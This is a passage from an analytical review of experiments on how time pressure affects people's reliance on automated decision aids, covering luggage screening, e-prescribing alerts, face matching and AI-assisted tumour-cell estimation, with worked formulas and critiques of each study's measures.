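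Participants also seem to have filtered, concentrating on the most likely area when they could not search everywhere properly. During each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, participants were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with five they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when it was in that quarter. Filtering uses limited time efficiently, but it would also help a smuggler who knew where screeners expected weapons to be.

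The aid also reduced searching. When there was no weapon, participants with the aid stopped earlier and left more of the image covered. One participant never searched a harmless bag when the aid was available. But the reduction was not significantly larger with five seconds than with ten, and the researchers found no interaction between time pressure and the aid on any measure. Time pressure and the aid each reduced checking, but there was no evidence that time pressure made people depend on the aid more.

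The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because it compared only 21 people who had five seconds with 24 who had ten. The analysis also covered performance on all aided bags, whereas dependence on an aid is easiest to see on the bags where the aid is wrong. Each participant saw 16 false alarms from the aid and only two misses.

Time pressure also made participants less willing to report a weapon. Their response criterion rose from −0.244 with ten seconds to −0.048 with five. The rules may explain some of this shift, because a bag counted as harmless if the participant did not answer in time. Participants who ran out of time while still undecided would therefore seem less willing to report a weapon than they were. The aid made participants more willing to report a weapon, as one would expect from an aid that raised many false alarms.

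Rieger and colleagues suggest that their time limit was too long, their aid too unreliable and their task too easy to make people depend on the aid. Earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others used much stricter time limits and found greater dependence. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey have since studied the question again.

### When following the aid is sensible

The table compares participants' performance in the 2021 study with the aid's own, to show what they would have gained by copying the aid. Sensitivity is a variant of *d*′ that does not require the two curves to have equal width. The percentages for weapons and harmless bags follow from the study's averages and the number of errors the researchers programmed into the aid.

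| Source of the decision | Sensitivity | Weapons flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.59 | 97% | 27% | 85% |
| Participants with 10 seconds | 2.81 | 94% | 14% | 90% |
| Participants with 5 seconds | 1.96 | 85% | 18% | 84% |

The participants' figures combine trials with and without the aid, so they do not measure only how well people perform alone. The aid made no significant difference to sensitivity, which suggests that combining the trials did not distort these figures greatly. However, the aid reduced the share of correct answers from 88.3% to 86.3%.

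Participants distinguished weapons from harmless objects better than the aid did when they had ten seconds, but clearly worse when they had five. A person who relied on her own judgement with ten seconds and on the aid with five would be using the more sensitive source each time. Following the aid more often under time pressure could therefore be a reasonable change of strategy, though an auditor who saw only the increase might call it automation bias.

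Copying the aid would raise a hurried participant's overall accuracy only from about 84% to 85%, because the aid flagged so many harmless bags. Whether copying was worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a weapon than to search a harmless bag by hand.

A hurried participant who copied the aid would miss about 12 fewer weapons per 100 bags that contained one, but would wrongly flag about 9 more per 100 harmless bags. Half of the bags in the experiment contained a weapon, so copying was better if missing a weapon was at least 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm. For participants with ten seconds, copying was better only if a missed weapon was at least five to six times as bad.

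Airports are different because weapons are rare. If one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon and the error rates stayed the same, copying the aid with five seconds to decide would be justified only if missing a weapon were nearly 800 times as bad as a false alarm. With ten seconds, a miss would have to be about 5,500 times as bad. Many people would accept that missing a gun on an aircraft is 800 times as bad as a false alarm. But the error rates would probably change, since people who rarely see a weapon may become less willing to report one.

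Copying and ignoring the aid are not the only options. If the aid and the person made independent errors, and the aid showed how strong its evidence was, someone who combined both sources perfectly would have a sensitivity of

√(1.96² + 2.59²) ≈ 3.2

with five seconds, which is better than either source alone. With ten seconds it would be about 3.8. These figures are upper limits for this experiment, because the aid gave only a red or green verdict. Still, the participants' sensitivity with the aid was not significantly higher than without it, so they gained little from it at either time limit. The hurried participants in particular might have done better if they had relied on it more.

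Following an aid can still be unsafe when time is short. Deciding whether to rely on it requires knowing how well it performs on the cases at hand, which a person under time pressure seldom knows. Even if following the aid gives better results on average, its mistakes would still get through. If it consistently missed one kind of weapon, everyone who copied it would miss that kind too.

### Load without a deadline

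Researchers often treat time pressure as one form of workload, along with difficulty, interruptions and fatigue. Peron (2007) argues in *The effects of task demands and cognitive resources on information acquisition* that the effort-accuracy framework of Payne and colleagues does not sufficiently distinguish the effects of different demands. The distinction matters here because people can often compensate for a hard or tiring task by taking longer, which a deadline prevents.

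The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied the difficulty of the cases and whether students were interrupted. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribed medicines for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Simple cases contained six pieces of information, such as symptoms, allergies and requested medicines, and complex ones contained 17. In some of the simple cases, the program interrupted the students with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three facts.

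Students received correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Those with incorrect alerts got no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

With no alerts, students failed to catch the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, and incorrect ones increased it to 78%. The table below shows how often students made errors when the alerts were incorrect.

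| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine after a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 79% | 60% |
| Complex | 75% | 64% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions had a significant effect on automation bias. The test of complexity was probably too weak to show much about the effect of difficulty. Students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine almost as often in simple cases (46%) as in complex ones (48%), so the complex cases, though longer, may have been hardly more difficult. But in a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people did worse at a monitoring task when they had to remember the safe limits for each reading instead of seeing them marked on a gauge.

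The interruptions may have been too easy to recover from. Students could still see their half-finished orders on the screen and had ample time to resume them. A doctor who has to see another patient within two minutes does not have that time. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about interruptions that use up time she needs for checking. It does show that automation bias can be common without a pressing deadline, so removing time pressure would not necessarily eliminate it.

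Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) studied fatigue in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. They had 32 engineering students manage faults in AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. Each student worked one session during the day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, when half of the students were rested and half were sleep-deprived.

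Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tired students did. The tired students had also checked more. Over the night sessions, students made 97% of the checks needed to verify the aid's diagnoses and spent an average of 22.7 seconds on a diagnosis, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds during the day.

Judging from the click logs, many of the daytime errors seem to have happened because students did not fully check the diagnosis. Rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made an average of 61.5% of the necessary checks for that fault, while those who rejected it had made all of them. In the group's 2012 publication, by contrast, most of the students who erred in the first experiment had opened everything they needed. The dominant mechanism can therefore vary between groups of students, even with the same simulation.

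Reichenbach and colleagues explain the night-time results with Hockey's theory that people under strain protect their most important task by putting more effort into it and letting their performance on less important ones decline. The tired students did rate their effort as higher, and they responded more slowly to the communication icon, one of their side tasks. They may also have checked more to stay awake.

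The groups were small, and when the aid failed they differed in their earlier experience as well as in sleep. The students who were tired at that point had done their first session rested, so they might have learned more careful habits from it than those who had started at night. A stronger design would give every student the same first session and deprive half of them of sleep before the second.

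If the explanation is right, the tired students compensated for their condition by taking three extra seconds, which they could do because the simulation let them finish checking before they sent a repair order. Under a fixed limit of 15 seconds, they would have had to check faster or leave something out. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the extra care may appear only when the overall workload is fairly low. An experiment that combined sleep loss with a strict time limit could show whether tired people remain more careful than rested ones when neither group has time to check everything.

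## Time pressure when the aid gives a yes-or-no verdict

Many automated aids give one of two verdicts, such as "weapon" or "no weapon", or "same person" or "different people". People can only agree or disagree, so researchers can count how often they accept right and wrong verdicts. Findings on time pressure still conflict. Some researchers report that hurried people follow the aid more, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign of this in their 2021 luggage experiment. Later authors have cited work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence both that time pressure increases reliance and that it reduces it.

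### When a deadline improved decisions

In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Stephen Rice's group reported that people depend more on automation when they are hurried. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but hurt it when the aid was not.

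*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the results of another paper that Rice and Keller published in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they matched or beat the aid.

The unhurried participants overruled an aid that performed better than they did, which is the opposite of automation bias. The deadline helped because it discouraged participants from overruling the aid.

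People can also keep this habit after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University looked for targets in two sessions, each either hurried or unhurried, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again, and they kept following the aid when they had time to overrule it. They had apparently learned that following the aid worked well, but they would have learned the same habit from an aid that was about to become less accurate.

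### Better accuracy and more commission errors

Greater compliance can improve a person's overall accuracy and increase her commission errors at the same time. Let *h* be the share of cases she would get right alone, *p* the share the aid gets right, and *r* the share of their disagreements in which she adopts the aid's verdict. If she gives way to wrong verdicts as readily as to right ones, her accuracy with the aid is

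*A* = *h* + *r*(*p* − *h*).

Following the aid more often improves a user's accuracy when the aid is more accurate than she is. She also accepts more of its wrong verdicts, however accurate it is.

Suppose a luggage screener has an aid that is right for 95% of bags. With ample time, she would judge 80% of bags correctly on her own, and she follows the aid in a fifth of the cases where she disagrees with it. When hurried, she would judge only 70% correctly on her own, but she follows the aid in four-fifths of those cases. The table shows her results for 1,000 bags, assuming the bags the aid gets wrong are no harder for her than the others.

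| Aid's verdict | Bags | Correct with ample time | Correct when hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 798 | 893 |
| Wrong | 50 | 32 | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 900 |

The deadline raises her accuracy from 83% to 90%. But she also agrees with the aid on 43 of the bags it gets wrong, up from 18. She would have misjudged some of those anyway, so the errors she makes only because she followed the aid increase from 8 to 28. Whether the deadline seems to help or harm therefore depends on whether one looks at all the bags or only at those the aid got wrong.

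Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same pattern in an air traffic control task where people detected conflicts between aircraft. People with an aid were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

The table can't show why the screener follows the aid. She might copy its verdict on 80% of the bags without looking at them and judge the rest herself, which is non-verification. Or she might inspect every bag and accept the aid's verdict in 80% of the cases where she disagrees with it, which is discounting. Both produce the figures in the right-hand column, so an investigator needs a record of her search to tell them apart.

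People can also follow the aid more under time pressure without being biased. In the earlier signal-detection example, three-quarters of the marked bags contained a weapon, so the best criterion for a screener with a sensitivity of 2 was ln(1/3) / 2, or about −0.55. If a deadline cuts her sensitivity to 1, the best criterion becomes ln(1/3) / 1, or about −1.10. Her own evidence is now weaker, so she should let the aid's verdict shift her criterion twice as far. Earlier research suggests that people generally shift their criterion in the direction of the aid's verdict but by less than the best amount, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes as a "sluggish" strategy.

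Under the formula, a person who is less accurate than the aid can't beat it by following it more, because even when *r* is 1 she only matches it. If the hurried participants in Rice and Keller's study beat the aid, and not just by luck, they must have overruled its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones, so at least some of them were still using their own evidence.

### Advice before or after the search

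Rieger and Manzey looked for the same benefit in luggage screening and didn't find it. Their paper *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2022. In two laboratory experiments, participants judged X-ray images with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable aid. Each participant had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds to inspect others.

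The experiments differed in when people saw the advice. In the first, participants saw it before they inspected the image, and time pressure made their performance worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, they saw it after inspecting the image but before making their final decision, and time pressure reduced performance only for people working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

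Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. This may be because a screener who has already searched a bag knows how sure she is. If she found nothing but searched only half of the bag, she can give the aid's verdict more weight. When the verdict comes first, it may change how she searches, so that her own judgement adds less to it. These explanations are inferences, and the evidence that order matters comes from comparing two experiments, not from randomly assigning people to one order or the other.

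The second experiment doesn't show that people relied on the aid more when they were hurried. According to the formula, if someone follows the aid in a constant share *r* of disagreements, a deadline lowers her accuracy by only 1 − *r* times as much as it would without the aid. If *r* is 0.7 at both time limits, a loss of ten percentage points without the aid becomes a loss of three with it, which an experiment could easily miss.

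Rosbach and colleagues write that Rieger and Manzey (2022) observed "reduced reliance" in time-critical situations. By contrast, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, write that participants in the same luggage study agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and they treat this as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance. In their abstract, Rieger and Manzey report the effect on performance but not whether reliance rose or fell. Performance can fall in either case.

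The first experiment could be used to argue that time pressure reduced reliance, but only by assuming that the aid improved accuracy by the same amount in each condition. Suppose a screener's accuracy alone falls from 85% to 75% under time pressure, and an aid that is right 95% of the time adds four percentage points in both conditions. By the formula, she followed the aid in 40% of disagreements with ample time and in only 20% under pressure. Finding that time pressure lowered accuracy both with and without an aid is much weaker evidence for that assumption than finding that the two losses were equal.

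Rosbach and colleagues might instead have meant Rieger and Manzey's other paper from that time, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (published online in 2022 and in print in 2024), but its results fit "reduced reliance" even less well. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either unaided or with a highly reliable aid. They uncovered the image with the mouse, as in the 2021 luggage experiment. The time limit changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other.

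In both experiments, time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked without the aid but not when they had it. People searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this to mean that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly (non-verification). Person and aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone, so participants would have done better still by copying it.

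The smaller search in the letter task suggests that people saw the verdict before they searched, unless they cut their search short because they expected one. If they did see it first, advice can offset the harm from a deadline without coming last, and some other difference between the tasks must explain why it did so for letters but not for luggage.

Putting the advice last may also take longer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw an AI's advice first than when they gave their own answer first. Over-reliance on the later advice increased marginally under time pressure. The researchers did not vary the time for the two stages separately, so they could not tell whether people had too little time to form the first answer or to reconsider it.

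### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured reliance more directly, by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Their 129 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at 78 pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a second answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

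Participants changed their answer for 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds, 17.0% when they had five and 14.8% when they had ten. The aid also improved their accuracy significantly more with two seconds than with ten. Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that hurried people were more willing to defer to the aid. The table below gives the accuracy of their first answers, calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. It also compares their final accuracy with what the formula predicts if the share of disagreements in which they adopted the aid's verdict stayed at half.

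| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Predicted, if *r* is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |

The predictions are all within half a percentage point of the results. If people's willingness to switch to the aid's answer was the same however much time they had, that is therefore enough to explain why the aid helped hurried people more. With less time, their first answers were worse and conflicted with the aid more often, so they had more chances to switch. Hua and colleagues make the same point about the number of switches.

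How much reliance increased also depends on the measure. The number of switches rose, but the share of disagreements that ended in a switch barely changed. Final answers agreed with the aid for roughly four in five pairs, whether people had seen the faces for two seconds or ten. Any of these could be used to measure reliance, but only the number of switches supports the paper's title.

The experiment provides less evidence about commission errors, because the aid gave only two wrong verdicts at each time limit. After participants saw a wrong verdict, their accuracy on these pairs fell by 44.4% of its initial value with two seconds, 45.3% with five and 31.1% with ten. This pattern would fit an increase in bias under time pressure, but the interaction was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues note that settling the question would require a longer test with more wrong verdicts.

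Over the whole experiment, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times on the aid's advice, and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times. They switched more often when they were less confident. When the aid was right, they switched to its verdict on 30% of the pairs where they had first marked their answer as a guess, and on 6.7% where they had marked it as definite. When the aid was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. Relying on the aid most when unsure is sensible, but it gave participants little protection on the difficult pairs where the aid was wrong.

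The faces disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants' errors can't have come from seeing the advice and then deciding not to look. They probably weighed a faint impression of the faces against a system they knew was right more than nine times in ten. Someone who is right 63% of the time should usually side with such a system, and a participant who always did so would have scored 92.3%. By that standard, participants relied on the system too little at every time limit.

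### Why the experiments disagree

Stricter deadlines may explain why Rice's group found more dependence, as Rieger and colleagues suggested, but the number of seconds is a poor measure of strictness. People usually take five or six seconds to compare unfamiliar faces without a deadline, so a two-second limit removes most of their normal time and a ten-second limit removes little.

A five-second limit was much less demanding in an experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) had 24 students supervise simulated drones while an aid drew red boxes around possible targets in images. The aid was right either 40% or 80% of the time, and students had five or ten seconds to accept or correct its choices. Even when they had ten seconds, they took only 2.5 to 2.8 seconds on average.

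Students were nevertheless more accurate overall with the shorter limit. The whole advantage came from the more reliable aid, with which they averaged 85.5% at five seconds and 77.8% at ten. With the less reliable aid, they were slightly less accurate at five seconds (84.9%) than at ten (86.0%). This looks like Rice's result, but it could also reflect how the software handled timeouts. If a student ran out of time, it accepted the aid's choice, so a shorter limit could make students seem to comply more when they had not decided anything. Liu and colleagues also suggest that ten seconds may have been long enough for students to lose interest.

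A longer limit can still cause errors if checking is slow. In Tatasciore and Loft's (2024) *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people accepted or rejected an aid's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Salatino and colleagues report that participants had either 12 or 25 seconds, and that those with 12 detected fewer of the aid's errors. Rieger and Manzey's 4.5-second limit also worsened the performance of people working without the aid, yet the aid produced no gain, so a demanding deadline isn't enough to produce the benefit that Rice's group found.

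The aid's accuracy relative to the person's determines whether following the aid more would help, and this explains more of the pattern, but not all of it. Rice's group found that greater dependence helped with a reliable aid, and that hurried people did worse with an unreliable one, as the formula predicts. In the 2021 luggage experiment, people with ample time were better than the aid, so they had little reason to follow it more. But relative accuracy can't explain Rieger and Manzey's results with a highly reliable aid. The aid alone mostly did better than people using it, so they could have gained by following it more, but they didn't follow it more.

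Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers assign time limits. Rieger and Manzey gave every participant both limits, as did Hua and colleagues. If people who learn to follow an aid under pressure keep doing so afterwards, as the New Mexico students did, they will also follow it more on the unhurried trials, and the difference between the two conditions will look smaller than it would between separate groups.

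Task difficulty also matters. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that the habit of complying under time pressure helped less with easy targets than with difficult ones. The formula predicts this, because a person who can find easy targets quickly has little to gain from the aid. In Hua and colleagues' first experiment, which used an easier set of faces, the results pointed in the direction they expected but were not significant, possibly because people had done so well unaided.

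Harder tasks can make people follow an aid more or less. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sought help from automation more often in difficult tasks, and it influenced them more. But in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people complied less as the trials became harder. The aid also made more errors on harder trials, and the researchers suggest that people responded more to how difficult the trials were for the aid than to how difficult they were for themselves. To predict whether someone will follow an aid on a hard case, an investigator has to know whether that person expects the aid to be more likely to err on it too.

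Salatino and colleagues infer over-reliance from an experiment that didn't measure it. They had 36 military cadets and officers decide within 4 or 15 seconds whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without advice from an AI, which came after they had reviewed the scenario. Participants felt less responsible with the AI (69 against 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and under time pressure (71 against 73). Salatino and colleagues say this supports the hypothesis that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. However, the only significant effect they report on the decisions was that of scenario type, and the percentage of attacks doesn't show how often people followed the advice, or how often they followed it when it was wrong.

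A "no weapon" verdict can also be harder to check than a "weapon" verdict, because the screener has to search the whole bag to confirm it. A deadline should therefore leave more "no weapon" verdicts unchecked and increase the number of weapons that both the screener and the aid miss. The 2021 experiment gave researchers few chances to see this because its aid mostly raised false alarms.

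## Time pressure when the aid gives an estimate or a written answer

A luggage screener can only accept or reject a "no weapon" verdict, but someone who receives a number from an aid can move her own estimate part of the way towards it. If a deadline makes her move it further, her estimates will be less accurate whenever the aid is badly wrong, even if she never adopts its figure. A researcher who only counts how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one could miss this loss of accuracy.

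### Estimating tumour cells against a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues looked for both effects in the pathology experiment they published in March 2026. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. Pathologists normally estimate this by eye because counting the cells takes too long, and their estimates often differ.

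The AI was a working image-recognition model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its estimate appeared beside the image, with one example of a cell it had classed as tumour and one it had classed as normal. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had detected. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, a preliminary report by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), includes a picture of the screen. The request for an answer repeated the AI's figure, asking for an estimate "knowing the AI predicted 61%", so participants could hardly overlook it.

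In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers first tried about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short. They chose ten because the fastest pilot participant took that long on average. After three-quarters of the time, the screen blurred the image and the AI's output, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so it limited their viewing time more than their thinking time.

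| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression weight on the participant's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |

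Negative consultations, in which a participant moved from the correct side of 25% to the AI's incorrect side, made up about 7% of answers both with and without the countdown. Reliance rose significantly with the countdown (*p* = 0.017), as measured by the score that ignores the direction of a change. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthened anchoring and made automation bias more severe, but not more frequent.

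The 2024 preliminary report gives almost the same reliance scores, 0.49 and 0.55. All three publications describe the same 28 people and the same estimates, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### A stronger pull without more reversals

The two findings are compatible because a stronger pull on an estimate seldom changes which side of 25% it falls on. Suppose a pathologist gives the AI's figure a weight *w* and her own first estimate the rest, so that

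final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI's figure.

If the true share is below 25% and the AI's estimate is 40%, a weight of 0.41 (no countdown) moves her final estimate above 25% only if her first estimate was at least 14.6%. With a weight of 0.48 (countdown), a first estimate of 11.2% is enough. The countdown would therefore cause a new reversal only when her first estimate was between about 11% and 15%. If she started at 20%, she would end above 25% either way, at 28% without the countdown and just under 30% with it. If she started at 5%, she would stay below 25% both times.

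The countdown may still have affected reversals, even though there were 19 in each condition. With 280 answers per condition, the true rates could easily differ by four percentage points in either direction, and a rise from 7% to 11% would matter in a clinic. The difference could be even larger once we account for each participant having answered many times.

The 7% rate doesn't mean that the pathologists were unusually resistant to wrong advice, because Rosbach and colleagues divided the reversals by all the answers given with the AI, including those where its advice was right. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues tested 210 nurses and physicians between November 2023 and January 2024 on whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). Participants accepted nearly 40% of the AI's wrong answers, even though the study deliberately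 excluded time pressure. That percentage counts only images with wrong advice, and includes mistakes that participants would have made alone.

The evidence that the countdown made automation bias more severe is weaker than the evidence on reliance. In the negative consultations, participants missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 17.4. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. If the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 21 points.

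The size of these errors also depends on how wrong the AI was. Moving halfway towards an estimate that is 60 points too high produces a larger error than moving halfway towards one that is 30 points too high, although reliance is the same. In the preliminary report, reliance in these cases was 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it, but this difference is also small compared with the spread.

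Rosbach and colleagues fitted the regression weights separately for each condition and did not test whether the weights differed between conditions. In their other regressions on subsets of similar size, the standard error of the AI's weight was 0.03 to 0.04. If the standard errors were similar here, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 0.08, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.07. The evidence for a stronger pull therefore comes mainly from the reliance scores.

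### Anchoring or ordinary inconsistency?

The design suits a study of anchoring better than the usual procedure, in which people see advice immediately after giving their own answer. After two weeks, participants had probably forgotten most of their 20 estimates, and they saw the AI's figure before forming a new one. They could have started from that figure and adjusted too little.

The disadvantage is that a first estimate may differ from what the same person would have said alone two weeks later. A pathologist who says 23% one day might say 27% on another, even without seeing advice. No group repeated the task without the AI, so Rosbach and colleagues could not measure this inconsistency and subtract it.

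Their reliance score counts any difference between a pathologist's two estimates as reliance, even if the AI didn't cause it. Suppose she first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and she ignores it, but her second estimate is ten points higher or lower than her first. If it is 40%, her score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If it is 20%, her score is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. The average of these scores is about 0.38. If hurrying made her second estimate differ by 20 points instead, the average would rise to 0.67.

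When participants worked alone, their errors were larger with the countdown (*p* = 0.045 in a one-tailed test), so their estimates may well have been less consistent too. A higher reliance score could therefore partly reflect less careful estimates.

Inconsistency can mislead the regression too. The AI's figure and the pathologist's second estimate both tend to be high when an image contains many tumour cells. If her first estimate is unreliable, the AI's figure helps to predict her second one even if she never looks at it. Suppose her errors on the two occasions are unrelated and have a standard deviation of *s*, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of *a*, and the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of *t*. A regression will then give the ignored AI a weight of

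(1/*a*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*a*² + 1/*t*²).

With *t* = 25 and both *a* and *s* at 15, the weight is 0.42. If hurrying increases *s* to 18, the weight rises to 0.49. These numbers are invented, but even without any anchoring they produce almost the same weights as the experiment.

Real pathologists probably repeat many of their own errors, such as always overestimating large cells. Their first estimates would then predict their second ones better, and an AI they had ignored would appear less influential in the regression. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but measuring how much it explains would require a group that repeated the task without the AI.

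The same problem affects a comparison of good and bad advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues infer that participants partly recognised poor advice but could not disregard it. However, they sorted the cases by how good the first estimate was compared with the AI's. If a participant's first estimate was poor by chance, her second would probably be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI's estimate, even if she ignored the advice.

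Even a real increase in the AI's weight could be sensible. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and neither tends to overestimate or underestimate, the best weight on the AI is

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

If the AI were as accurate as the pathologists working alone without a countdown, the best weight to give its estimate would be 0.50. The pathologists' average error was about 13% larger with the countdown, which would raise the best weight to 0.56. The weight they actually gave the AI's estimate rose by about as much, so hurried participants may have relied on the AI more because their own estimates were worse.

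However, participants were almost as confident with the AI under the countdown (an average of 3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65). If they gave the AI more weight because they saw the image less well, they may not have done so deliberately.

### Advice that agrees with a first impression

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues used the same data to study confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. They expected time pressure to increase this bias in pathologists. Instead, the relationship they used to measure it weakened, and they suggest that automation bias may become dominant when time is short.

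They looked at cases where the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate stayed 0.65 points away from the AI's figure without the countdown and 0.56 points away with it. They interpret the smaller gap with the countdown as a sign that participants were less selective about which advice they accepted.

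But this number would also fall if participants gave all advice more weight. In the formula for the final estimate, the distance left between the person and the AI is 1 − *w* times the original distance. A rise in *w* from 0.35 to 0.44 would therefore lower the number from 0.65 to 0.56, whether or not the advice agreed with the participant's first impression. The fall adds little to the evidence that reliance increased.

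Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce such a relationship, so they also compared advice close to the first estimate with advice far from it. Participants gave close advice from the AI a weight of 0.60 and distant advice a weight of 0.43, which fits confirmation bias better than a fixed weight. The researchers did not make this comparison separately for hurried and unhurried answers, so their results can't show whether time pressure made participants less selective.

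### More time to overrule a prediction

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether people need time to move away from an AI's answer. They recruited 47 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as weekly study time, absences and past failures. They first made practice predictions for 15 students and learned the correct answer each time.

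In the main test, participants saw the AI's prediction with the facts about each of 36 students. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. In each block, the researchers reversed two correct predictions, choosing cases of medium difficulty that a trained participant should have been able to get right.

Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with a ten-second limit and 67% of the time with a 25-second limit. In a linear fit across all four time limits, the rejection rate rose by one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). For the other students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every limit. The extra time therefore helped participants reject errors they had the knowledge to spot, without making them more likely to disagree with the AI in general.

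Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring that people overcome with time. They represent the balance between passing and failing as

odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

Each ratio measures how strongly one source favours a pass over a fail. A person who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1. In this account, an anchored person has a β above 1 and so gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

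But more time could help even if β stays at 1. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, so a prediction of a pass should count as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of a pass. Suppose passing and failing seem equally likely beforehand, and the few facts a participant can read in ten seconds favour a fail by 4 to 1. She should accept the AI's prediction. If she reads everything in 25 seconds and the facts favour a fail by 8 to 1, she should reject it. Her mistake at ten seconds would come from incomplete verification rather than anchoring.

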